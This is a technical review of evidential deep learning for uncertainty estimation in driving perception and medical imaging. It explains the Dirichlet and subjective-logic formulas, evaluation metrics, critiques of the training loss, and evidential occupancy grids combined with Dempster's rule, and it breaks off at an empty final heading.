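# Evidential uncertainty methods in autonomous driving and medical imaging

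## How an evidential network states its uncertainty, and how a warning is scored

An evidential network is a neural network that classifies an image and, in the same step, measures how strongly the image supports that classification. For each class in its training data, it outputs a non-negative number, the evidence for that class. When the total evidence is low, the surrounding software can treat the answer as unreliable and, for example, slow a car down or pass a scan to a radiologist. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method on small image-recognition tasks. Other groups have since built it into the perception software of automated vehicles and into programs that outline tumours or suggest diagnoses.

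The method addresses a problem in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z_k into probabilities, exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). These sum to one, so one of the listed classes always ranks highest, even when none of them fits the input. A classifier with the classes car, pedestrian and road surface will return one of the three for a mattress lying in the lane. A chest X-ray classifier will return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a holiday photograph. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that a high softmax score does not show that the input resembles the network's training data.

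Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, not their overall level. The logits (10, 7, 6) and (−4, −7, −8) have the same gaps, so both give the first class a probability of 0.94. If the level indicates how well an image matches the training data, softmax discards that information.

Sensoy and colleagues showed the effect by rotating a handwritten digit 1 in front of a small softmax network. The network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability for both wrong answers. Their evidential network lowered its class probabilities and raised its uncertainty after about 50 degrees. The method's inventors ran this demonstration on only one digit, and a street or a CT scan is a much harder test.

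### From logits to evidence

Sensoy and colleagues replaced the network's softmax layer with a function that never returns a negative number. Its output is the evidence e_k for class k. Three such functions are common. ReLU keeps positive logits and sets negative ones to zero. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU, so a negative logit still produces a little evidence. The exponential, exp(z), grows fastest.

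The original work used ReLU, but most later work does not. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*. ReLU sets every negative logit to zero, so a training image can land in a region where the network produces no evidence and learns little from the image. Softplus shrinks that region, and the exponential shrinks it further.

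The evidence then fixes everything else. For K classes:

- α_k = e_k + 1, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution
- S = Σ α_k = Σ e_k + K, the strength
- p_k = α_k / S, the probability of class k
- b_k = e_k / S, the belief mass of class k
- u = K / S, the uncertainty mass, which many papers call vacuity

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. When all its parameters equal 1, every set is equally likely. As the parameters grow, the distribution concentrates around its average (p_1, …, p_K). An evidential network outputs a single set of probabilities, as an ordinary classifier does, and also how tightly the distribution clusters around that set.

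The mapping comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with opinions that may be partly or wholly uncommitted. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, whose rule for combining several sources is also used in vehicle mapping. An opinion assigns a belief b_k to each class k and leaves the remainder u uncommitted, and each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. The beliefs and the remainder add up to one because Σ b_k + u = (Σ e_k + K) / S = S / S. It also follows that p_k = b_k + u / K, so the network's probability for a class is the belief assigned to it plus an equal share of the remainder.

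The 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 is a convention. In subjective logic, it is the product of a base rate (here 1/K for every class) and a prior weight (here K). Gao and colleagues describe a variant that treats the weight as a setting to tune. Under the usual convention, having more classes increases u for the same total evidence. Ten units of total evidence give u = 2/12 = 0.17 in a two-class diagnosis and u = 20/30 = 0.67 in a road scene with twenty classes.

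The evidence function matters just as much. The same logits (10, 7, 6) give u = 0.12 under softplus and about 0.0001 under the exponential. A threshold such as "refer everything above 0.5" is therefore meaningful only when set for a particular network and task.

An evidential network can distinguish the logits (−4, −7, −8) from (10, 7, 6), but softmax cannot. Under softplus, the first set gives u = 0.99. However, the formulas above do not guarantee that an unfamiliar image will produce low logits. Gao and colleagues suggest reading e_k as a number of observations in favour of class k, but the network does not count observations; it learns to output these numbers from a training loss applied to familiar images. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) says only that unknown objects are "expected to generate little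 evidence" for any known class, since they are absent from training.

### Little evidence and conflicting evidence

The table gives four example outputs for a three-class problem. Its last column is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_k ln p_k, divided by ln K so that it runs from 0 (all probability on one class) to 1 (all classes equally probable).

| Evidence | α | S | Probabilities | u | Entropy |
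|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | 12 | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (1.3, 1.2, 1.1) | 3.6 | (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| (49, 49, 0) | (50, 50, 1) | 101 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| (99, 0, 0) | (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The top row shows a fairly confident answer based on modest evidence. In the second row, the network has almost no evidence, so u is close to its maximum. The bottom two rows come from *Invascal* (Turacan, Reichert and colleagues, 2026), a study of lidar (laser scanner) data from vehicles. Their uncertainty mass is practically the same, but one is a clear answer and the other is split evenly between two classes. Because u depends only on the total evidence, it does not measure conflict between classes, so *Invascal* also reports entropy.

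Entropy also has a limitation, because it can be nearly the same for very different amounts of evidence. It is 0.66 for (8, 1, 0) and 0.68 for (49, 49, 0), although the network has eleven times as much evidence for the second. Some researchers prefer a direct measure of conflict called dissonance, which Gao and colleagues define from the balance between belief masses. It is about 0.97 for the coin toss and zero for the clear answer. The distinction between missing and conflicting evidence resembles an older one in statistics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the image itself. Researchers usually take u as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

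How much the choice between u and entropy matters depends on the task. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) describes an evidential object detector for road scenes that estimates uncertainty about the edges of each bounding box. For this detector, u and entropy separated good predictions from bad about equally well.

### Three jobs for a warning

People use uncertainty scores to detect mistakes on familiar data, to flag unfamiliar inputs, and to attach correct probabilities to predictions. A network can do one of these well and another badly, so each needs to be measured separately.

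The most direct use of uncertainty is catching mistakes. When test images resemble the training images, the network's wrong predictions should have higher uncertainty than its right ones. One way to score this is to set an uncertainty threshold and count the predictions in each of the four cases described by Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) in *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis*: uncertain and wrong (a useful warning), certain and wrong (a silent error), certain and right, and uncertain and right (a false alarm). To avoid depending on one threshold, most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

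A clinic that plans to refer doubtful cases to a person needs a measure closer to that decision. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and the clinic sends the 200 most uncertain scans to a radiologist. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, the network is left with 20 errors in 800 scans, an error rate of 2.5% instead of 10%. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors, the clinic would catch only about 20 of them and the rate would stay at about 10%. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate of the retained predictions against the share retained. The area under it, the AURC, summarises performance across all referral rates, and lower is better. Some studies instead plot accuracy against the share of cases referred, where higher is better.

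AURC and error-detection AUROC are both imperfect for comparing two networks. A more accurate network gets a lower AURC even if it ranks doubtful cases no better, because it makes fewer errors. Error-detection AUROC removes that advantage, but it is calculated from each network's own mistakes, so it may favor a network that makes many obvious ones, which are easier to detect.

Testing whether a network flags unfamiliar inputs requires a different test set, one that mixes ordinary images with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, such as images of a kind of object or organ absent from training. Researchers then check how well the uncertainty separates the two groups. The OOD AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. A score can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful in traffic. A stricter measure is the false positive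 rate at 95% recall, which is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If an unknown obstacle covers 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel camera image, a system with a false positive rate of 10% at that threshold flags 950 obstacle pixels and roughly 100,000 pixels of ordinary road, sky and buildings, though its AUROC could still be 0.97.

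These results depend on the score as well as the network. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed softmax probabilities from the logits of both their ordinary and their evidential networks, and used one minus the top probability as the main OOD score for all of them. Using the same score makes the comparison of training methods fair, but it also means that their OOD figures do not test K / S, the quantity that evidential networks are designed to provide.

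Stating correct probabilities, or calibration, is the remaining job. Of all predictions that a network makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence (15 bins in the ultrasound study), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

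ECE = Σ (n_h / N) · |accuracy_h − confidence_h|

If 200 predictions have a confidence of about 0.9 and 140 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.2. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the top row of the table, (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), the score is 0.10 if the first class is correct and 1.26 if the second is. Lower is better for both measures.

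ECE is the more popular of the two and the easier to misread. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help pick out errors. The definition of confidence also varies, so ECE values from two papers may not be comparable. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) lists two versions, the top probability and 1 − u. For the coin toss in the table, the top probability is 0.50 and 1 − u is 0.97, so the same network could look well calibrated under one version and badly overconfident under the other.

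In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, an average over the whole image can hide poor calibration in the region that matters. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.020 over whole images but 0.169 inside the lesions. Most of an ultrasound image is easy background, which dominates the average.

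Segmentation studies also measure how closely the predicted regions match the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. If a predicted tumour and the true tumour each cover 100 pixels and share 80, IoU is 80/120 = 0.67 and Dice is 160/200 = 0.80. Road-scene studies mostly report IoU averaged over classes (mean IoU), and medical studies mostly report Dice.

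Calibration figures should be reported with overlap, because calibration can improve while the predictions get worse. Turacan and colleagues found that a standard evidential loss cut one network's ECE on the SemanticKITTI driving data from 6.0% to 2.5%, but mean IoU fell from 59.7% to 46.5%, and IoU for people fell from 63.7% to 3.7%.

Before a segmentation network can warn anyone, its designers must also choose the level at which it reports uncertainty. Huang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty for single pixels, for instances such as one lesion, and for whole subjects. Because a radiologist receives whole scans, millions of pixel values have to be combined into one number, and a simple average over the scan will dilute a small, very uncertain spot.

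### Rival methods and their cost

A warning from an evidential network is only interesting if it beats warnings that take less computation or are better established. The softmax baseline takes the least computation. It trains the same network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and uses the network's top probability or entropy as the warning. Like an evidential network, it needs one pass per image.

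Temperature scaling improves this baseline with very little computation. After training, it divides all logits by a single number T, fitted on held-out data, before applying softmax. With logits (4, 1, 0), the top probability is 0.94, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.74. A T below 1 sharpens the probabilities instead. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites its authors' earlier study of cervical cell images, where the method cut ECE by 85 to 95% without changing how well the network told the classes apart.

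This makes temperature scaling a strong baseline for any method meant to improve calibration, and a comparison is unfair if the ordinary network is not temperature-scaled. Song and colleagues fitted a temperature for every network, including the evidential ones.

Temperature scaling also has limits. In the breast ultrasound work, a single temperature raised overall ECE slightly, from 0.020 to 0.024, while a temperature that varies across the image lowered it to 0.0095. In *endoExplain* (2026), a study of a colonoscopy classifier, scaling lowered ECE from 0.0167 to 0.0115 but barely changed the Brier score. A temperature fitted on one hospital's images suits similar images, and the procedure does not adjust it when the images change.

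Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead measure how much several predictions disagree. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network is in use, running the same image through many times and comparing the predictions. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starting points. In both cases, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts: the average entropy of the individual predictions, and their average divergence from the mean, which measures disagreement. For example, if two networks both predict (0.5, 0.5) for two classes, the total entropy is 0.69, and all of it is ambiguity within the individual predictions. If one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the total is again 0.69, but 0.37 of it is disagreement. This disagreement plays the role that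 u plays in an evidential network.

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout require repeated computation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used ten networks for the ensemble and 100 passes for dropout in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Turacan and colleagues measured lidar processing speed on a high-end graphics card. The softmax network processed 70.8 frames per second, or 71.3 with temperature scaling, and their own evidential network processed 64.9. Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes processed 3.6. Vehicle lidars commonly deliver ten or more scans per second, so dropout at that setting cannot keep up. This is the main practical argument for evidential networks in cars. The argument is weaker in hospitals, where a scan can often wait a few seconds.

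A fast method is useful only if its warnings are good. Hofman and colleagues compared the methods using the same base network on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes. At setting aside likely errors, the plain softmax network was hard to beat, and the two evidential methods did consistently worse. At recognising photographs unlike anything in ImageNet, deep ensembles clearly beat the softmax network, and the evidential methods were again among the worst. Driving and diagnostic systems use far fewer than a thousand classes, and the ranking may differ with ten or twenty. Still, this recent comparison tested the methods under common conditions, and it puts the burden of proof on those who favour evidential methods.

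### Kinds of shift

A warning can score well on all of these measures when the test images come from the same source as the training images. It is harder to know how it will perform under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Four kinds of shift recur in studies of vehicles and medical images, and a warning should not respond to all of them in the same way.

Synthetic corruption is the easiest test to arrange. Researchers add increasing amounts of noise, blur or artificial fog to ordinary test images. The labels stay correct and the researchers control the severity, so they can check whether uncertainty rises with the error rate. However, a network may react to artificial fog but not to real fog, or the reverse.

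The typical shift for vehicles is a new place or new weather. The three lidar collections that Turacan and colleagues used cover suburban streets, an urban area, and rural roads in the rain, recorded with scanners of between 64 and 128 channels. Such collections test for shift only if a network trained on one is tested on another. Training and testing separately on each shows only that a method works in several places.

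In medicine, the counterpart is a new scanner or hospital, with different machines, settings and patients. Clean tests of this change are rarer than one might expect. In the public ultrasound collections that Song and colleagues assembled, each source supplied particular organs or diagnoses, so leaving out one source would have removed whole classes from training. They could run only a restricted test, in which networks trained on one collection classified 648 breast images from the other, without retraining or fitting a new temperature.

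Under all three of these shifts, the correct class is still one the network can predict. If a network classifies rainy images accurately, it should not raise an alarm about them, so a study that scores the warning by how well it separates rainy images from dry ones will reward false alarms. It is better to test whether uncertainty is still higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, and whether the stated probabilities still match the accuracy.

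A new class, such as the mattress in the lane or a disease missing from the training data, is different because every answer the network can give is wrong. Song and colleagues tested for this by showing 1,669 fetal and 2,149 lung ultrasound images to networks trained on other organs. OOD measures suit this problem, but the difficulty of the test depends heavily on what the researchers choose as unfamiliar. Hofman and colleagues therefore report "near" cases, which resemble the training classes, separately from "far" ones such as close-ups of textures. Lung tissue is fairly far for a network trained only on breast, kidney and liver. A rare tumour that looks much like a common one is nearer, and it is the kind of case a clinic would most want the network to flag.

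## What training rewards, and why evidence can stay high on unfamiliar images

An evidential network flags an unfamiliar object only if it outputs little evidence for that object. It learns how much evidence to output by minimising a loss, which is a score of its output on each training image. Any tendency to output less evidence for unfamiliar objects must therefore come from the loss or from the features the network learns while minimising it.

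### The standard loss

Sensoy and colleagues proposed the loss that later versions modify. For one training image, let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is

L = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1) + λ · KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The squared error is the Brier score of the network's probabilities. It falls as the true class gains probability. The variance term measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads around those probabilities, and it shrinks as the strength S grows.

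The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's Dirichlet distribution is from the one that represents no evidence. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Before comparing them, the method resets the true class's parameter to 1 (the result is α̃), so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes.

For the evidence (8, 1, 0) from the table in the previous section, the variance adds 0.03 to the Brier score. At full weight, the penalty adds 0.27 if the first class is correct, since one unit of evidence is wrong, and 2.12 if the second class is correct, since eight units are wrong.

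Sensoy and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain why the penalty is needed. A network may learn that a large circle is evidence for a zero, but some sixes also contain a large circle. If such sixes are rare in the training data, removing this evidence can raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps it. The penalty raises the loss for keeping it. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network cannot classify correctly. They raise the penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), because a full penalty from the start could push hard images to zero evidence before the network has learned to classify them.

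### Why evidence keeps growing

Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026) prove in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* that the KL penalty does not limit evidence for the true class. Suppose the network assigns evidence c to the true class and none to the others. With four classes, the Dirichlet parameters are (1 + c, 1, 1, 1). The penalty resets the true class's parameter to 1, which gives the no-evidence distribution (1, 1, 1, 1). The penalty is therefore zero for every c and λ.

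That leaves the squared error and the variance. The true class has probability (1 + c)/(4 + c) and each of the others has 1/(4 + c), which gives

L(c) = 12 / (c + 4)² + 6(c + 2) / ((c + 4)² (c + 5))

With no evidence the loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. It then falls steadily towards zero but never reaches it.

| Evidence c for the true class | Probability of the true class | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
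| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.043 |
| 36 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.0018 |

No finite amount of evidence minimises this loss. This also holds for a network with softplus outputs, which cannot give the wrong classes exactly zero evidence but can get arbitrarily close.

The reduction in loss from adding evidence shrinks quickly. Going from 36 to 96 units lowers the loss by less than 0.01. In practice, training stops at a finite level of evidence that depends partly on the number of epochs and the learning rate, as well as on the images.

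Many evidential networks replace the squared error with a cross-entropy loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of networks that label a top-down map around a vehicle, shows that this loss also keeps falling as evidence grows. In the four-class example it equals 1/(c + 1) + 1/(c + 2) + 1/(c + 3), which is still 0.17 at c = 16, against 0.043 for the squared-error version, so the pull toward more evidence is stronger. Consistent with this, Sensoy and colleagues tried the cross-entropy version and rejected it because it produced excessively high belief masses.

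In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained 40 small networks on the same 1,000 synthetic data points, using an averaged loss with no penalty. The Dirichlet parameters were still rising after 15,000 epochs. Adding a penalty on the evidence for all classes, including the true one, slowed the growth considerably.

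### What this means for a warning threshold

Hasan and colleagues also show that uncertainty and confidence constrain each other. Because p_k = b_k + u/K and no belief mass can exceed 1 − u,

top probability ≤ 1 − (K − 1)u / K

With four classes and u = 0.2, the top probability can be at most 0.85. A network that classified every image correctly at u = 0.2 would therefore understate its accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. To be well calibrated on easy images, it must bring u close to zero on them.

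Under this bound, if a clinic accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.9, every accepted answer in a four-class task has a u of at most 0.13. But a low u does not imply a high probability, as in the earlier example of evenly split evidence (49, 49, 0). A threshold on u therefore cannot replace a threshold on probability, and a system that needs to catch both ambiguous and unfamiliar images has to check both values.

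Because evidence can grow without bound, training the same network for longer can raise the evidence on familiar images, and the uncertainty u of one such image may fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without any new data. The system would then refer fewer scans at the old threshold. Developers therefore need to set the threshold on held-out images after every training run. Even then, the held-out images show only how the threshold performs on similar images.

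### Images outside the training set

The standard loss is a sum over training images, so it does not penalize high evidence on any other input. If a network is trained on scans from one manufacturer, nothing in the loss requires evidence to fall on another manufacturer's scans. The same is true of a sofa on a motorway if no training image contains one.

The evidence for an unfamiliar image depends on features the network learned for classifying its training images. If a large circle counts as evidence for a zero in a network trained only on digits, the letter O may also produce high evidence for a zero, since there were no letters in training to correct this. Similarly, an unknown vehicle with ordinary wheels could produce evidence for "car".

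Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that a network can raise its true-class evidence simply by enlarging its features and weights. The larger weights amplify any input, including random noise, so noise also receives high evidence.

Evidence still often falls on unfamiliar images. Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and showed it letters, and trained another on five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and showed it the other five. In both tests the evidential network gave less confident predictions than dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks, probably because features that distinguish one digit from another are often weak or absent in other images. These results were promising, but the tests used tiny images and measured the entropy of the probabilities rather than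 u. Other networks or other kinds of unfamiliar images may give different results.

The standard method does not require evidence to be low on unfamiliar images. Developers can add this requirement, for example by training on outlier images, modelling the density of familiar features or using Wasserstein losses, all of which driving researchers have tried.

### Does the spread measure missing knowledge?

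Even for familiar images, critics dispute the usual reading of u as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that training labels provide no correct spread for the loss to compare with the network's answer. Labels are like repeated tosses of a coin, which reveal its probability of heads but not how uncertain an observer should be about that probability.

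Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex, so a probability drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution scores, on average, no better than the distribution's mean. Without a penalty, the loss is therefore lowest when the distribution has no spread. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is lowest when the network is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.7. The same is true after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, although 10,000 tosses give far more information about the coin than 10 do.

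A penalty on answers with no spread prevents this, but the penalty's weight then affects the result. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the remaining uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10. After 10,000 tosses, it was 3.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 6.5 with a weight of 10. Uncertainty shrank at both weights as tosses accumulated, but its size still depended largely on the weight the designer chose.

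Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the proofs by Bengs and colleagues and replaced them with a more exact result. For the cross-entropy version with a penalty on all classes, the optimal strength on a familiar image is S = K + 1/λ. With four classes, that fixes u at 0.04 for λ = 0.01 and at 0.29 for λ = 0.1, however many scans the network was trained on. When they trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples of real images, test accuracy rose while the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

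This formula does not apply to the original loss, which exempts the true class from the penalty. Hasan and colleagues' calculation shows that infinite evidence minimizes that loss for a clear-cut image. Neither loss makes the evidence depend on the number of similar images in the training data.

To test the evidential networks' spread, Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 new training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. This variation shows how much a prediction depends on the particular training data used. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from it, especially in the range of inputs with no training data, and none of the penalty weights they tried eliminated the difference. They call the penalty an "uncertainty budget" because its weight fixes the total uncertainty that the network distributes across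 its training points.

The experiment used one-dimensional synthetic data, and Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that their standard depends on the network and optimiser and is not a ground truth. But the theoretical argument does not rely on that experiment, and the constant uncertainty that Shen and colleagues measured on real images supports the same conclusion. A value such as u = 0.1 should not be read as a measure of how much the network has yet to learn.

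### Ranking without measuring, and revised losses

Defenders of evidential networks can reply that a warning only has to rank bad cases above good ones, not measure ignorance. The critics largely accept this. Jürgens and colleagues write that recognising unfamiliar inputs needs only relative uncertainty, which probably explains the method's good results on such tasks.

Shen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation by comparing evidential networks with energy-based detectors. These detectors combine all of a classifier's logits into one score, −ln Σ exp(z_k), and treat a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Total evidence plays nearly the same role. If this explanation is right, an ordinary classifier's logits may provide part of the benefit of evidential networks, so a fair comparison should include the energy score as well as softmax confidence.

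Their experiments also show that u can rank images well by uncertainty even when its values are a poor measure of that uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the smallest penalty weights gave the best detection of unfamiliar images. But at λ = 0.0001 their formula gives a u of about 0.001 for a familiar image, so a threshold of 0.5 would make little sense even if the ranking were excellent.

In road and medical studies, a high AUROC is evidence that a warning works on the tested shift, but it does not justify a fixed threshold. A change of scanner could raise or lower the uncertainty u across all images, and the clinic would then refer far more or far fewer of them. The ranking of images by u also has to be tested for each kind of shift, because the training loss does not guarantee it.

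Several groups have revised the loss instead. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, drop both the variance term and the KL penalty. They argue that the variance term pushes the network towards infinite evidence and that the penalty erases information carried by the amount of evidence. Their version, Re-EDL, keeps only the squared error and makes the prior weight, normally K, a setting to tune. They report better uncertainty estimates on image and video benchmarks. But the squared error still falls towards zero as true-class evidence c grows. In the four-class example with the usual prior weight, it is 12/(c + 4)², so Re-EDL weakens the incentive to increase evidence but doesn't limit how high evidence can go.

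Tang and colleagues do limit how far evidence can grow. They treat the class probabilities as unknown quantities to infer, a technique called variational inference, and derive a KL penalty on all classes, including the true one. In the four-class example, with a penalty weight of 0.01 the loss is lowest near c = 30, where u is 0.12, and with a weight of 0.1 it is lowest near c = 6, where u is about 0.4. The designer's choice of weight therefore again determines how uncertain the network is on familiar images.

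Tang and colleagues also replace the last layer with one that compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class. Enlarging the features then no longer raises the evidence, and each trained network has a maximum evidence that no input can exceed. This limits false evidence on an unknown object but does not guarantee that it is low. Tang and colleagues report gains over other evidential methods on image, medical and driving data. They also prove that a prior of exactly 1, added to each evidence value, minimises their theoretical bound on error, but Chen and colleagues find no reason to fix the prior at 1.

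Yu and colleagues instead give less weight to training pixels that the network already classifies confidently. This slows the growth of evidence on easy pixels, which make up most of a road map.

Shen and colleagues come closest to answering the faithfulness critique. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gives its uncertainty a definite meaning, the disagreement between models trained on different data, and that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. On CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, this network was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and errors. Training the extra networks takes more computation, but a vehicle would still need only one pass per image.

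## Occupancy maps and the combination of sensors in vehicles

Vehicle engineers used evidence theory to build occupancy grids well before anyone trained an evidential network. An occupancy grid is a top-down map that divides the area around a vehicle into small cells, often 10 to 20 centimetres wide, and records whether something stands in each one. Evidence in these maps came from counting sensor readings, so more evidence meant more observations, which is not guaranteed when a network learns to predict evidence.

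Alberto Elfes introduced occupancy grids in 1989. Each cell held a single number, the probability that the cell was occupied. Pagac, Nebot and Durrant-Whyte published an evidential version for autonomous vehicles in 1998. Capellier, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2021) write in *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* that Caroline, a driverless car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge in the US, combined lidar and stereo cameras in an evidential grid.

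A single occupancy probability cannot distinguish a cell that no sensor has seen from one with conflicting readings, although the two call for different driving. A cell hidden behind a parked van has a probability of 0.5. So does a cell that one strong reading shows as occupied and another shows as free, perhaps because a cyclist has just left it. An evidential grid stores three masses for each cell, for "occupied", "free" and "unknown", which add up to one. The hidden cell has the masses (0, 0, 1), while the disputed cell might have about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05).

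These are the belief masses and uncertainty mass of a two-class evidential network, so masses of 0.6 for "occupied" and 0.4 for "unknown" correspond to three units of evidence for "occupied" and none for "free".

### Dempster's rule

Each sensor reading gives a cell its own three masses, and Dempster's rule merges them. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other. "Occupied" times "occupied" or "unknown" supports "occupied", and the same pattern holds for "free". "Occupied" times "free" supports neither, because a cell cannot be both. The rule adds these contradictory products into the conflict C, discards it, and scales up the rest so that the total is one again. With O, F and U for the three masses:

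- C = O₁F₂ + F₁O₂
- occupied = (O₁O₂ + O₁U₂ + U₁O₂) / (1 − C)
- free = (F₁F₂ + F₁U₂ + U₁F₂) / (1 − C)
- unknown = U₁U₂ / (1 − C)

Suppose a lidar reading gives a cell occupied 0.6 and unknown 0.4, and a radar reading gives the same cell free 0.3 and unknown 0.7. The conflict is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the remaining products add up to 0.82. The result is

- occupied = 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 0.51
- free = 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.82 = 0.15
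- unknown = 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 0.34

The unknown mass is now lower than in either reading, although the sensors disagree. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, prove that Dempster's rule can never raise the unknown mass. A low unknown mass therefore shows that a cell has been observed, but the observations may still conflict. Yager's rule, a common alternative, adds the conflict to "unknown" instead of discarding it. For the same cell, it gives occupied 0.42, free 0.12 and unknown 0.46.

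Conflict can also help detect moving objects. If the map marks a cell as empty road and a new scan finds an obstacle there, something has probably moved into it. Capellier and colleagues use this conflict to keep passing vehicles out of their road map, though it also produces false alarms at road edges, where the labels are ambiguous.

### Discounting and double counting

When a sensor is unreliable, the software can discount its readings before combining them. Discounting multiplies the masses for "occupied" and "free" by a reliability between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to "unknown". If fog lowers the lidar's reliability to 0.5 in the example above, its reading becomes occupied 0.3 and unknown 0.7. Combined with the same radar reading, the cell then has occupied 0.23, free 0.23 and unknown 0.54. At a reliability of zero the lidar has no influence, because combining a reading with a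 fully unknown one changes nothing. The calculation is simple, but someone has to choose the reliability, which can vary over time and across the scene.

Dempster's rule also assumes that its sources are independent. Suppose a sensor model wrongly assigns a hidden cell a mass of 0.1 for "occupied" and 0.9 for "unknown" on every scan. The rule treats each repetition as new evidence, so the mass for "occupied" reaches 0.65 after ten scans and 0.88 after twenty, although the vehicle has learned nothing new. Capellier and colleagues call this problem "data incest". It becomes serious once a neural network supplies the readings, because a network can produce estimates for places its sensor never reached and repeat them ten times a second.

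### Comparison with ordinary probabilities

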